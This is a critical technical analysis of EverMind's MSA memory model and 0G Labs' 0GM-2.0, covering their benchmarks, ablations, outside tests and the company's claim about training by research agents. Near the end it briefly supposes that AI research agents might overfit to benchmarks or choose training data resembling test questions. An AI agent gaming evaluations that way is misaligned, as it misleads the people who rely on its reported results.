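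On MS MARCO, RAG scored about 3.03 whether a model with 4 billion parameters or one with 235 billion wrote the answers, which suggests that something other than reading ability held the score down, possibly the form of the answers. EverMind had fine-tuned its model on question-answering, with training data that included almost half a million MS MARCO queries, while the RAG systems used general-purpose models. Under the judge's rules, a chat model can lose a point for adding a sentence of explanation to a correct answer, which a model that has learned to answer in the style of the references would avoid. This is only an inference, but some later results also support it.

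MSA lost to the best of the larger systems on five of the nine datasets. It did worst on MuSiQue, where it scored 2.211 against 2.647, or 16.5% lower. MuSiQue's questions require chains of two to four facts, and no system in the comparison averaged 3 or more on them. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the rival's greater size and reasoning ability. On MuSiQue, Llama 3.3 70B also reached 2.614, while no RAG system with the 4-billion-parameter model exceeded 2.095. Those scores fit the explanation, but it doesn't account for 2WikiMultiHopQA, another multi-hop dataset, where MSA easily beat both large models.

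NarrativeQA is the only dataset where MSA lost to RAG with the same Qwen model. The paper gives the shortfall as 0.9%, but that is the gap to the larger systems. MSA trailed the same-model system by 6.7%. Adding a reranker more than doubled that system's score with a single passage, from 1.611 to 3.638. MSA may have fallen behind because it encodes every document before there is a question, while a reranker reads each passage together with the question.

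Seven of the nine memory banks held less than 1.5 million tokens, and three would have fitted into the 1-million-token window of today's leading models. The largest, TriviaQA's, held 10 million tokens, compared with the 100 million that EverMind advertises and the 120 million that 0G Labs claims for 0GM-2.0. None of the nine datasets consists of conversations.

### The one test that reaches 100 million tokens

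Chen and colleagues tested the model on MS MARCO questions while enlarging its memory bank from 16,000 to 100 million tokens. Its average score fell from 4.023 to 3.669, or 8.8%. If every answer scored either 5 (correct) or 1 (wrong), that would be a drop from 76% correct to 67%. The unmodified Qwen model, which had to read all the text in its context window, scored below 1.5 by 512,000 tokens. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 started at about 3.6 to 3.7 and declined as the text grew, and neither could process anywhere near 100 million tokens.

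This is the best result in the paper. MS MARCO's passages are roughly 100 tokens long, so the full bank held about a million of them if EverMind stored each one as a document. Even at that size, the model usually found the relevant passages.

The change in the model's score as the collection grows is better evidence about its memory than the score at any one size. At 16,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 could read the entire collection directly, yet the 4-billion-parameter model outscored it by more than 0.3 points. Memory capacity can't explain a lead at that size, but a closer match to the style of the reference answers could.

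MS MARCO is also a fairly easy test, since one passage is usually enough to answer the question. The largest bank in any multi-hop test was MuSiQue's, with 1.41 million tokens. EverMind has therefore published no evidence that its model can combine facts from a memory of 10 million tokens, let alone 100 million. The difficulty also depends on what the added passages are about. If the question concerns knee injuries, a million passages about tax law do less harm than a few dozen about knees, because the tax passages are easy to reject.

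The scores on the curve can't be compared with those in the table of nine datasets. In the table, MSA scored 4.141 with 7.34 million tokens, which is higher than its scores at similar sizes on the curve and even at the curve's starting point. EverMind lists the 100-million-token benchmark separately from the ordinary MS MARCO one, so the two probably use different questions.

### Needles in a haystack

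In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the researcher hides a short piece of information (the needle) in a long text and asks the model for it. Chen and colleagues used eight versions of this test from RULER, a collection of long-context tests. Some have a single needle, and others have several needles or decoys. The model's average accuracy was 98.77% at 32,000 tokens and 94.84% at 1 million. The next table compares the models at 1 million tokens. The figure for Qwen2.5-14B-1M comes from the anonymous code notes.

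| Model | Accuracy at 1 million tokens |
|---|---|
| MSA | 94.84% |
| RL-MemoryAgent-14B | 92.66% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 80.78% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 52.53% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the unmodified model | 24.69% |

The comparison with the unmodified model is striking but not very informative. A commenter in chaosprint's thread on Hacker News called it unfair to compare a system that searches with models that don't, and pointed out that the differences are much smaller when the other system can search too. RL-MemoryAgent-14B, which reads a text in pieces and keeps notes, was only about two percentage points behind MSA.

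MSA's error rate rose from 1.2% at 32,000 tokens to 5.2% at 1 million, where the test stopped. That is a hundredth of the advertised capacity, and the test covers only lengths that current models can handle without a separate memory.

Needle tests are also easier than most real uses of a memory. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes the needle as a string that stands out for its "clear irrelevance" to the text around it. According to *NeedleChain* (2025), such a test measures only "partial and shallow comprehension" because most of the haystack is irrelevant to the question. The question also often repeats words from the needle. *VTCBench* (2025) contrasts this with NoLiMa, a harder variant in which the question and the needle share no words, so the model has to connect them by meaning.

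Questions to a conversational memory are often like NoLiMa's. A user who wrote "I've given up dairy" in March may ask in October whether a lasagne recipe is suitable. The March message contains neither "lasagne" nor "recipe", and it is one of hundreds about food. *MSA Survey* adds that real systems must also handle changing facts, limits on which data each user may see, and requests to trace an answer to its source. EverMind's benchmarks don't cover any of these requirements.

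### What happened when EverMind removed parts of the method

To understand how MSA gets its results, the researchers ran an ablation study on four of the nine datasets, removing one component at a time and measuring how much worse the model did. They started from MSA-S1, the model after the first stage of fine-tuning. MSA-S2, the finished model, also went through a second stage with longer contexts.

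| Version | Average | MS MARCO | Natural Questions | DuReader | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA-S2, the finished model | 3.976 | 4.141 | 3.545 | 4.155 | 4.061 |
| MSA-S1 | 3.694 | 3.197 | 3.493 | 4.064 | 4.020 |
| MSA-S1 without repeated searches | 3.497 | 3.175 | 3.485 | 4.076 | 3.250 |
| MSA-S1 without continued pre-training | 2.537 | 2.267 | 2.448 | 3.144 | 2.289 |
| MSA-S1 without the original text | 2.325 | 2.625 | 2.190 | 2.186 | 2.297 |

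The second stage of fine-tuning raised the average score by 7.6%, with nearly all of the gain on MS MARCO, where the score rose from 3.197 to 4.141. Before this stage, MSA was barely ahead of RAG on that dataset. Chen and colleagues credit the longer contexts, which is consistent with MS MARCO having by far the largest bank of the four datasets. But EverMind also removed faulty examples from the training data at this stage, so the study can't separate the effects of the two changes. A score for MSA-S1 on TriviaQA, which has a 10-million-token bank, would have helped to separate them.

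**Repeated searches.** Without Memory Interleave, the loop in which the model reads what it has found and searches again, the HotpotQA score fell by 19%, from 4.020 to 3.250. Scores on the other three datasets hardly changed, as one would expect if their questions need only one search. Plain RAG with the same Qwen model and ten passages scored 3.787 on HotpotQA, so it did better than MSA-S1 when each searched only once. MSA's strength on multi-hop questions therefore seems to come more from the second search than from the memory format. A RAG system can also search twice, but Chen and colleagues didn't report a baseline that does.

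The paper's limitations section describes the Memory Interleave loop as only a possible remedy for the method's trouble with closely linked evidence, and one that still needs a more efficient and principled design. The low MuSiQue score is consistent with this limitation.

EverMind also tried skipping the long continued pre-training stage and going directly to fine-tuning. The average score fell by 31%, to 2.537, and the HotpotQA score fell most, by 43%. Fine-tuning alone evidently didn't teach the router to find the right documents, and the router's errors build up over repeated searches. Anyone who adapts MSA to another model, as 0G Labs did, therefore needs a large training run for the router or some substitute for it.

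The model's scores fell most when it could no longer fetch the original text of the documents it had named and had to answer from the compressed keys and values. The average score fell by 37%, from 3.694 to 2.325, and the score on DuReader almost halved. Plain RAG with ten passages averaged 3.421 on the same four datasets, so the compressed memory on its own did much worse than pasting search results into the prompt.

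The 100-million-token compressed memory therefore works mainly as an index. It helps the model find passages, but the model has to reread them as text to answer well, so an operator must store the full text alongside the vectors. The result may somewhat understate how useful the vectors are, because EverMind trained the model to use the text. A model trained from the beginning without it might get more out of the vectors.

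### An outside test of the released model

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, UC Berkeley and UT Austin, July 2026) reports the only independent measurements of MSA-4B found so far. It evaluates only whether a model finds the right passage, not the answer the model then writes. The measure is Recall@1, the share of questions for which the system's first choice is the passage marked as correct.

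The researchers took 400 MS MARCO questions and gave each one its correct passage plus 24 "hard negatives", passages that resemble a good answer but aren't marked as one. This made a collection of 10,000 passages, or about 1 million tokens. For smaller collections, they kept the 400 correct passages and added a random selection of the hard negatives. They compared MSA-4B with BlockSearch, their own 0.6-billion-parameter model that reads the whole collection through its attention, and with an ordinary embedding search built on the same small Qwen model as BlockSearch.

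| Passages | MSA-4B | BlockSearch | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 93.8% | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| 1,000 | 70.2% | 75.2% | |
| 2,500 | 42.2% | 43.8% | |
| 5,000 | 27.5% | 18.8% | 38.5% |
| 10,000 | 16.0% | 0.2% | 20.2% |

At a million tokens, MSA had found 95% of the needles, but it ranked the right MS MARCO passage first for only 16% of the questions. Gollapudi and colleagues conclude that it "degrades sharply on real retrieval tasks", and by more than the embedding search did. With 400 questions, the 4-point gap at 10,000 passages could be chance, but the 11-point gap at 5,000 is too large to be. A conventional search model with about a seventh of MSA's parameters did at least as well at finding passages.

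These results don't directly contradict EverMind's, because Recall@1 is much stricter than the judge's score. MSA can select several documents and read them all before it answers, so it may still answer correctly when the right passage ranks third. Recall@1 also accepts only the marked passage, although several MS MARCO passages can answer the same question. That probably made this dataset unusually hard. On HotpotQA, the same embedding search still found the right passage among 10,000 79.5% of the time.

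The steep fall came mostly from the memory filling up with near-duplicates, rather than from the size of the collection. There were only 100 hard negatives across all 400 questions when the collection held 500 passages, but 24 for every question when it held 10,000. Somebody who discusses the same project with a model every day for two years would create that kind of memory, and EverMind may never have tested it when producing its 100-million-token curve.

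If MSA is no better than embedding search at finding passages, its lead over RAG in EverMind's table must come largely from its repeated searches, its freedom to choose how many documents to read, its fine-tuning on question-answering, or some combination of these. A well-built RAG system could use all three.

One finding of Gollapudi and colleagues supports MSA's design. They traced BlockSearch's collapse to the softmax, which divides a fixed total weight among all the passages. As irrelevant passages accumulated, the correct passage's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. When they restricted attention to a selection of documents, much as MSA does, and sharpened the softmax for large collections, BlockSearch's score on 10,000 passages rose from 0.2% to 20.0%. Selecting documents before attending to them seems necessary at this scale.

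### Releases and attempts at replication

Chen and colleagues submitted the paper on 6 March 2026, and no revised version has turned up. In late March the code page still marked the code and model as "Coming Soon". EverMind has since released the model's weights under the permissive MIT licence, along with the benchmark data and the programs for running and scoring the tests. Anyone with suitable hardware can now check the published scores, including the one at 100 million tokens, but no independent rerun of that test has appeared.

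*MSA × Qwen3.5*, the small re-implementation that used a thousandth of EverMind's training data, is the closest thing to a replication of the training. Its first version was built on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, and its developer later moved the code to one with 4 billion. The model card describes the method but lists no scores to compare with EverMind's. The publishing account's name, "william-0g", suggests a connection with 0G Labs, though the card doesn't mention the company.

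Two questions from early readers remain open. The GitHub reader who objected to the method's name also asked, in *Clarification on Multi-hop Inference Pipeline, Re-routing Overhead, SFT Details, and Naming Convention*, how well the model handles collections unlike those it trained on. Neither set of experiments answers this, because at least three of the nine test datasets also supplied training questions, and the outside results above come from one of those three. On Hacker News, a commenter wanted to see a task that no lookup could solve, such as writing assembly code after loading all of Intel's processor manuals into the memory. The answers to all of EverMind's test questions already appear somewhere in the documents.

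## How 0GM-2.0 was built

EverMind's model answers questions about a fixed collection of documents. 0G Labs wanted a model that remembers a conversation still in progress, and says it made one by rebuilding MSA at 35 billion parameters, almost nine times the size of EverMind's model. According to Riley, the memory in the resulting system, CMSA, grows as the conversation proceeds, and the model decides when to consult it.

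0G's catalogue says the conversation history is stored "inside the model". The history can't be in the 35 billion parameters, because they don't change in ordinary use, so the phrase probably means that the model's own router searches a store outside the parameters. Riley writes that the model doesn't rely "solely" on external retrieval, so it may use some. The limit of 120 million tokens applies per account, so each account must have its own store. If that store is a memory bank with the dimensions of EverMind's, it takes up 207 GB when full, about three times as much as the model's parameters. The system must also keep the original text, because it is supposed to quote messages and averaged vectors can't reproduce exact wording.

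0GM-2.0 adds a step to MSA in which the model decides whether to search its memory. EverMind's model searches its memory for every question, and decides only which documents to read and when to stop. In a conversation, many messages need no search. A model can respond to "Thanks, now make it shorter" from its context window. Skipping the search avoids comparing the message with 1.9 million chunks and keeps irrelevant old messages out of the answer.

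But the model can also fail to search when it should. In the earlier lasagne example, there is no sign in the October question that an old message matters, so a model that doesn't look back may approve a recipe with cheese. EverMind's benchmarks couldn't detect this error because all their questions were about the stored documents. 0G may have trained the model to write a marker that starts a search, or to call the memory as a tool. Riley doesn't say which method 0G used or how often the model decides correctly, and neither detail is in the catalogue.

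### What a conversation requires of a memory

**Writing while in use.** MSA encodes complete documents, but a conversation arrives in pieces. The method can cope with this in principle, because a token's key and value depend only on earlier tokens. New text leaves the stored vectors unchanged, except for the average of the last, unfinished chunk. If that chunk has 40 tokens so far, a 41st changes its averaged key to

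K̄_new = (40 K̄_old + k₄₁) / 41

The system can carry on like this as long as it keeps the ordinary KV cache of the unfinished document.

Deciding which vectors to save is harder. While the conversation is in the context window, the model computes keys and values for every message, and each message can attend to everything before it. MSA's bank instead holds documents that the model read separately, with positions numbered from zero in each. 0G could encode every message a second time in isolation, which roughly doubles the work of reading, or it could save the vectors from the window. In the window's vectors, the "he" of "He has started a job in Leeds" would already have attended to Tom's name, which would fix one of MSA's main weaknesses. But those vectors would have different position numbers, and a router trained on isolated documents might search them badly. Riley says only that the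 memory expands, not which vectors it saves.

The router ranks documents, so the dialogue has to be divided into documents. The table compares three ways to divide a full memory of 120 million tokens, using assumed document lengths.

| Unit | Tokens per document | Documents | Chunks | Text of ten documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 50 | 2.4 million | 2.4 million | 500 tokens |
| One topic | 1,000 | 120,000 | 1.92 million | 10,000 tokens |
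| One day | 20,000 | 6,000 | 1.88 million | 200,000 tokens |

Single messages take few tokens to reread but lose their context if the model encodes them in isolation. Whole days keep the context, but the text of ten days would nearly fill 0GM-2.0's window of 262,144 tokens. Dividing the text by topic is a reasonable compromise, although the system must then recognise when the topic changes. The catalogue's promise to quote original messages is compatible with all three options, since a model can quote one message from a day's text.

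A growing memory gets harder to search, whatever its unit. Wu, Chen and colleagues report in *Back to Basics* that relevant evidence becomes increasingly isolated as a conversation grows. They suggest that this sparsity may limit conversational memories more than architecture does. If so, a clever design for CMSA would help less than one might expect.

After Tom's move from Leeds to York in the earlier example, the bank would hold both messages. MSA's router ranks them by similarity to the question, not by date. If it finds only the older one, the model will quote it word for word and still be wrong. A system that keeps a running summary can overwrite the old fact, but it permanently loses any detail left out of the summary. The public descriptions of CMSA don't explain how the model detects that a later message has replaced an earlier one.

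If the text of each message includes its date, the model can tell which of two messages is older and work out that "last summer" in a message from January 2026 means the summer of 2025. Dates help less with finding the right message. If a user asks "What was I working on just before my holiday?", the relevant message may have nothing in common with the question except its date. The router would have to find the holiday first and then search by time, and nothing in EverMind's scoring formula does that. Neither Riley nor the catalogue mentions dates.

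### 0GMem, an earlier memory outside the model

0G had already tackled all four problems in ordinary software. 0G Foundation's *0GMem* is an open-source program that stores a conversation outside the language model and adds what it finds to the model's input, as RAG does. It does much of its work when a message arrives, extracting the people and things in the message and the relations between them, and working out the dates of events. It stores negations as separate facts, since a search for what Alice likes could otherwise return a message saying that she does not like sushi.

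Every 100 messages, a language model divides the recent conversation into topics and extracts facts and causes from each. The program gives the facts confidence scores and tracks contradictions. It represents order in time with Allen's interval algebra, which defines 13 possible relations between two periods, such as "before", "during" and "overlaps".

When a question comes in, a language model can plan which of eight kinds of search to run, including keyword search, embedding search and search by date. It then checks whether the results are sufficient and makes a new plan if they aren't. This loop resembles Memory Interleave, but the program stores everything as readable text, dates and relations. Its drawback is that it needs extra calls to a language model, by default OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to organise and search the messages.

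0G Foundation tested 0GMem on LoCoMo, a benchmark with 1,986 questions about ten long conversations. It answered 88.67% of them correctly.

| Type of question | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (meant to provoke a wrong answer) | 426 of 446 | 95.5% |
| Open-domain | 781 of 841 | 92.9% |
| Single-hop | 231 of 282 | 81.9% |
| Temporal | 262 of 321 | 81.6% |
| Multi-hop | 61 of 96 | 63.5% |

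The weakest result is on multi-hop questions, and 0G bases its case for 0GM-2.0 on questions of this kind. This weakness may be one reason the company wanted a different kind of memory.

The project's short description advertises 96% accuracy, but this matches only the result for three of the ten conversations, 585 correct answers out of 605. If both results came from the same settings, accuracy on the other seven was 85.2%. 0G Foundation also lists a human score of 87.9 next to its own 88.67%. The human figure is an F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, so the comparison doesn't show that 0GMem outperforms people. The project's notes include a caution about such comparisons.

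LoCoMo is also a weak test of very large memories. Even a conversation of 900 messages with 40 tokens each has only 36,000 tokens, and would fit into 0GM-2.0's context window seven times over. LoCoMo is still closer to the product's purpose than any of EverMind's tests, because it consists of dated dialogue from several sessions. A LoCoMo score for 0GM-2.0 would be the natural way to check whether the built-in memory improves on the older software, but Riley doesn't report one.

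A related project, 0G Foundation's *Forever Persistent AI Agent Memory with 0G Storage*, records every prompt, response and tool call of a coding agent for use in later sessions. It isn't known whether 0G reused any of this software in 0GM-2.0. 0G could, for example, have used it to add dates to messages or divide them into topics before the model encodes them.

### 0GM-1.0 and the likely base model

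0G also prepared for 0GM-2.0 by building 0GM-1.0, a language model without a special memory. In its 14 May announcement, 0G (2026) describes the model as a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B fine-tuned for programming and tool use. A preview had appeared on 27 April, according to Featherless' *0G-AI/0GM-1.0-35B-A3B-0427* (2026). The context window is 262,144 tokens, and users can extend it to about a million.

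The "A3B" in the name means that only about 3 billion of the 35 billion parameters are active for any one token, because Qwen's model is a mixture of experts. An ordinary, "dense" model uses nearly all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with many small networks, called experts, and a selector picks a few of them for each token. In 0GM-1.0, the selector picks 8 of 256 experts, and one additional expert runs for every token. (Developers usually call the selector a router, but it is unrelated to the router that searches a memory bank.) The model needs enough hardware to hold all 35 billion parameters, but it computes about as fast as a small dense model.

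0G reports that the fine-tuned model scored higher than the Qwen model on all four of its tests, though on three of them the difference was only a few questions. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, the score rose from 70% to 83.33%, or from 21 to 25 correct answers if the test had the usual 30 questions. The gains on GSM-8K and MATH-500, also mathematics tests, amount to one question each. The most reliable gain was on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning with about 12,000 questions, where the score rose from 75.75% to 77.62%. None of the four tests measures long memory.

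0G later made a variant with Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. According to 0G's catalogue, a second model with 4 billion parameters scores the possible next tokens and steers the main model towards more helpful and less harmful answers. 0G presents this variant as an alignment project, and it has no obvious connection to the memory.

0GM-2.0 is probably based on the same Qwen model or the closely related Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The catalogue lists both with 35 billion parameters and a window of 262,144 tokens, the same as 0GM-2.0, and 0G already had experience with one of them. The matching window is weak evidence by itself, since several unrelated models have the same one. The matching parameter count is stronger evidence, but only a model card or a statement from the company could confirm the base model.

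If it is correct, the jump from 4 to 35 billion parameters would come with about a quarter less computation per token, apart from attention and the memory search. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, so 0GM-2.0 would need about 6 billion, compared with 8 billion for EverMind's dense model. The larger model could store far more knowledge. It would also be a newer and stronger language model to begin with, so better scores than EverMind's wouldn't by themselves show that CMSA is a better memory than MSA.

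The shared base would have made the rebuilding harder in one respect, because recent Qwen models combine ordinary attention with linear attention, in which a layer keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it with every token. Such a layer has no separate key for each earlier token, so MSA has no keys to average and search. EverMind's base had ordinary attention in all 36 layers, and its router searched in the last 18. On a mixed model, 0G would have had to limit the search to the ordinary layers or convert some of the others. Searching in fewer layers would make the memory bank smaller than 207 GB but give the model fewer chances to find the right document.

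### What 0G has released

| | 0GM-1.0 | 0GM-2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 35 billion | 35 billion |
| Active parameters per token | about 3 billion | not found |
| Base model | Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | not found |
| Weights | public | not found |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | not found |
| Model card | public | not found |
| Training data | not named in the announcement | not found |
| Input | text and images | text |
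| Context window | 262,144 tokens | 262,144 tokens |
| Longest output | 32,768 tokens | about 65,000 tokens |

No technical report on 0GM-2.0 has turned up either. Outsiders can use the model through the online service, but they can't inspect its router, measure its memory bank or rerun the company's tests on their own hardware. Anyone can, however, download the weights (trained parameters) of 0GM-1.0 and run or modify that model under the permissive Apache licence.

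The only public code that might be connected to this work is the small re-implementation of MSA from the account "william-0g". Even if it comes from 0G, it is evidence of at most an early experiment.

Other companies have released more information about similar models. MemTensor and Nvidia published MemT-1.0-Pro, a model with a built-in memory, in November 2026. *记忆张量联合英伟达推出 MemT‑1.0‑Pro 记忆原生大模型，已在 Hugging Face 开源* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the model's base model, active parameter count, amount of training data (34 billion tokens) and licence, and says the weights are public. Tencent's *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B*, a memory model close to 0GM-2.0 in size, comes with weights, a model card, an Apache licence and a paper. 0G may still publish the same for 0GM-2.0, which has been out for only two days.

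### The claim about AI research agents

The title of 0G's announcement credits the training to "self-improving AI research agents" and presents 0GM-2.0 as the first and largest memory model made this way. A research agent is a language model that plans experiments, writes and runs the code for them, and uses the results to plan the next ones. Riley's article and the catalogue don't mention these agents. The sources found so far don't describe which models 0G used as agents, what choices the agents made, or what the company's staff did.

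It is unclear from the claim how much of the work the agents did. Staff may have chosen the method and the data, and the agents may only have tried out settings such as the learning rate. At the other extreme, the agents may have chosen the data, redesigned the attention layers and decided when the model was finished. "Self-improving" could also mean several things, such as agents that keep notes on earlier experiments, rewrite their own instructions, or train their own successors.

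0G has used the word "trained" loosely before. It says both the pre-training and the post-training of 0GM-1.0 ran on its own computing network. But Alibaba had already pre-trained the Qwen model that 0G started from, so 0G can have added at most a further round of pre-training.

"Largest" also has to be read narrowly. MemT-1.0-Pro has 554 billion parameters, and 杨's report shows that even the smallest model in the MemT family has 36 billion. 0GM-2.0 can have the most parameters only among memory models trained by research agents, and it may be the only one. 0G may instead be referring to the model's capacity of 120 million tokens.

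The modest version of the claim is plausible because MSA has many settings that an agent could vary, including the chunk size, the number of documents, which layers search, the temperature and the balance between the two losses. Every trial ends in a score, so the agent can see whether a change helped.

Such trials needn't cost much. Training takes about six operations per active parameter and token, so a run as long as EverMind's continued pre-training, on a model with 3 billion active parameters, needs

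6 × 3 billion × 158.95 billion ≈ 2.9 × 10²¹ operations

At 125 trillion operations a second per GPU, that is about 6,400 GPU-hours, or four days on 64 GPUs. A trial with a thousandth of the data would take a single GPU less than seven hours. (This is a lower bound, because mixture-of-experts models rarely use hardware so efficiently.) Agents could therefore have run hundreds of small experiments before one full-length run. Whether they did is another matter, and the following evidence would help to settle it:

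- a log of the experiments, with the reason for each, its result and the computing time it took
- the instructions that staff gave the agents, and a record of every time a person stepped in
- a comparison with the same method and computing budget, but with settings chosen by people or at random
- for "self-improving", a test in which later versions of the agents found better models than earlier versions did with the same resources
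- results on a benchmark that neither the agents nor the staff had used during development.

The last item also matters for the company's benchmark results. An agent that tries many versions of a model and keeps the best will partly select for luck. Suppose an average score on a 5-point scale varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and an agent tests 100 equally good versions. The best score will be about 0.125 points too high on average. That error is small, but the agents could also have chosen training data that resembles the test questions, which could raise scores much more. 0G would need to show that it kept the ten benchmarks out of the agents' reach.

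## How 0GM-2.0 scored against other models

0G Labs compared 0GM-2.0 with the original MSA model and nine models from other developers on ten question-answering benchmarks. Riley reports the number of benchmarks on which 0GM-2.0 beat each model.

| Compared with | Benchmarks won by 0GM-2.0 | Benchmarks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Original MSA | 10 | none |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra | 7 each | TriviaQA, NarrativeQA, PopQA |
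| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra | 9 each | TriviaQA |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash, MiMo 2.6 Flash | 10 each | none |

0GM-2.0 won 79 of 90 comparisons against the nine outside models. According to the company, it also had a higher average than Opus, Fable and Astra. Its losses on TriviaQA were narrow, and its widest lead over Sonnet and Terra was on MuSiQue. Of the ten benchmarks, MuSiQue also showed the largest gain over the original MSA, from 2.69 out of 5 to 4.48. If every answer scored either 5 or 1, that would be a rise from 42% correct to 87%.

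0G says three of the four models in the last row are up to 15 times larger than 0GM-2.0, which would mean up to 525 billion parameters. These are probably the three Chinese models, since Anthropic doesn't publish Haiku's size.

The two MuSiQue scores are the only ones in Riley's article, and no full table has turned up. That makes the wins hard to weigh, because a lead of 0.01 points counts the same as a lead of 1 point. If two systems were equally good and each benchmark were a coin toss, one particular system would win at least seven of ten about 17% of the time, but at least nine only about 1% of the time. These percentages are rough because real benchmarks overlap in what they measure. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the results against the smaller models, and a somewhat better one for the seven wins against the strongest. The higher average doesn't settle the matter either,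 because a one-point lead on MuSiQue alone would add 0.1 to an average over ten benchmarks.

### The ten benchmarks

Riley names only MuSiQue, TriviaQA, NarrativeQA and PopQA. All four are among the nine datasets that EverMind used for the original model, so 0G probably reused all nine and added one more. If so, 0GM-2.0 beat the three strongest rivals on all three multi-hop datasets (MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA), as well as on MS MARCO, Natural Questions, DuReader and the unknown tenth dataset.

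The test package that EverMind released with its model contains eleven sets: the nine from the paper, a smaller version of TriviaQA, and the 100-million-token version of MS MARCO. Either of the last two could be the tenth benchmark, but neither is an obvious fit. 0GM-2.0 lost only one benchmark to Sonnet and Terra, so if both versions of TriviaQA were included, it must have lost one and won the other. If 0G had tested the model on 100 million tokens, it would have had good reason to advertise the result. The tenth benchmark may also be something else, such as a set of conversations.

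**MuSiQue** contains multi-hop questions that its creators composed from simpler ones. One of them, reproduced in a collection called *router dataset*, asks who runs the school system in a certain country. It doesn't name the country, but places it on the natural boundary between two others, one that hosted "the tournament" and one "where A Don is from". To answer it, a system has to establish four facts:

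1. which country A Don is from
2. which country hosted the tournament
3. which country lies on the boundary between those two
4. who runs the schools there.

The reference answer is a ministry. A search on the question's wording would find passages about school systems all over the world, and the right one can be identified only after the first three steps. The phrase "the tournament" is also a problem, because a handful of passages may describe only one tournament, but a memory of over a million tokens could describe dozens.

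**TriviaQA** consists of quiz questions, typically with a name or a place as the answer. A made-up example is "Which Italian city hosted the 2006 Winter Olympics?" One good passage is enough to answer such a question, and a large language model can often answer it without one.

**PopQA** consists of questions about single facts on people and things, some famous and some obscure. *MIRAGE*, a benchmark for RAG systems, includes the PopQA question "What is John Mayne's occupation?" and lists "journalist", "journo" and "journalists" as correct answers.

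**NarrativeQA** is a set of questions about the plots of books and films, such as why a character leaves home. Its question writers worked from plot summaries, so a question may share few words with the scene that answers it.

### Where knowledge from training helps

Riley writes that NarrativeQA and PopQA favour knowledge memorised in training. A model that has memorised the host of the 2006 Winter Olympics can answer correctly even if the search returns the wrong passage. The same applies to the plot of a well-known novel, since the training data may include summaries, reviews and school essays as well as the book itself. Larger models can usually store more such facts, so they can answer more questions correctly when the search fails.

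EverMind's results support this explanation for TriviaQA. The original MSA beat RAG with the same small Qwen model on that dataset but lost to RAG with Llama 3.3 70B. On NarrativeQA, it lost even to RAG with the same small model, which had no advantage in knowledge, so the memory design may partly explain 0GM-2.0's loss there. The explanation for PopQA is less clear, because the original MSA slightly outscored the larger RAG systems on it.

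Asking every model the same questions without documents would show how many each could already answer. If Fable answered 80% of the TriviaQA questions that way and 0GM-2.0 only 50%, a narrow loss for 0GM-2.0 with documents would suggest that its memory works well.

The advantage would also mostly disappear in the use 0G has in mind. No model's training data includes what a particular user said about a landlord in March, or why a company's programmers renamed a file, so 0GM-2.0's three losses matter less for private material like this. But as far as anyone outside 0G can tell, the benchmarks don't contain any such material, so its wins don't guarantee that it would do better there either.

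### The rivals' retrieval setup

In 0G's tests, the rival models all used the same retrieval setup, while 0GM-2.0 used its own memory. The results therefore compare whole systems, each made up of a language model and a way to find information. That comparison is reasonable, since customers buy whole systems, but it doesn't show that 0GM-2.0 is a better language model than Fable or Astra, or that a built-in memory is better than the best external search.

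Using one setup for all the rivals makes the comparison among them fair, but a weakness in that setup would lower all their scores. Opus, Fable and Astra come from two companies, yet they won and lost against 0GM-2.0 on the same benchmarks. The shared search could explain this pattern, but so could the benchmarks themselves.

Suppose a question needs three passages, and a single search has an independent 70% chance of finding each one. The model then receives all three 34% of the time. Even a model that made perfect use of the passages, scoring 5 when it had all three and 1 otherwise, would average only about 2.4. A more capable model could do better only by filling the gaps with knowledge from training.

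The details of the setup matter just as much. When Chen and colleagues gave the small Qwen model five passages instead of one on 2WikiMultiHopQA, its score rose from 1.065 to 3.055. Changing that single setting produced a bigger improvement than 0GM-2.0's gain over MSA on MuSiQue. Adding a reranker normally helps, but with one passage on the same dataset, it lowered the score of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model from 2.646 to 1.855. A reranker ranks passages by how well they match the question, and a multi-hop question often depends on a passage that doesn't match it well.

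Riley doesn't mention whether the rivals could search more than once, which is the most important missing detail. Without its Memory Interleave loop, the original MSA lost 19% of its HotpotQA score. If 0GM-2.0 kept the loop while the rivals had only one search, its lead on MuSiQue would reflect repeated searching more than where the memory is. Claude and GPT models can call a search tool as often as they need, and coding agents do this routinely. Riley also doesn't mention how many passages the rivals received or which search model chose them.

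Several further runs would separate the possible explanations.

| Run | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Rivals with a search tool they can use repeatedly | whether the lead remains when both sides can follow a chain of facts |
| Rivals with the whole collection in the context window | whether a search is needed at all |
| 0GM-2.0's base model with the shared retrieval setup | how much the memory adds to the same language model |
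| Every model with the correct passages supplied | how well each one reads and reasons |
| Every model with no passages | how much each one knows from training |

The most surprising omission from Riley's list of rivals is the base model. Comparing 0GM-2.0 with the same model without the memory would show what the memory contributes, and EverMind did this for its own model. Riley's list contains no Qwen model, although 0GM-2.0 is probably based on one. It also has no Gemini model and no other model with a built-in memory.

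### Small collections and a large memory

EverMind's document collections for DuReader, NarrativeQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA each fit in a 1-million-token context window, so if 0G used them, some of the rival models may not have needed retrieval on those benchmarks. The DuReader collection is only about 6% larger than 0GM-2.0's own context window.

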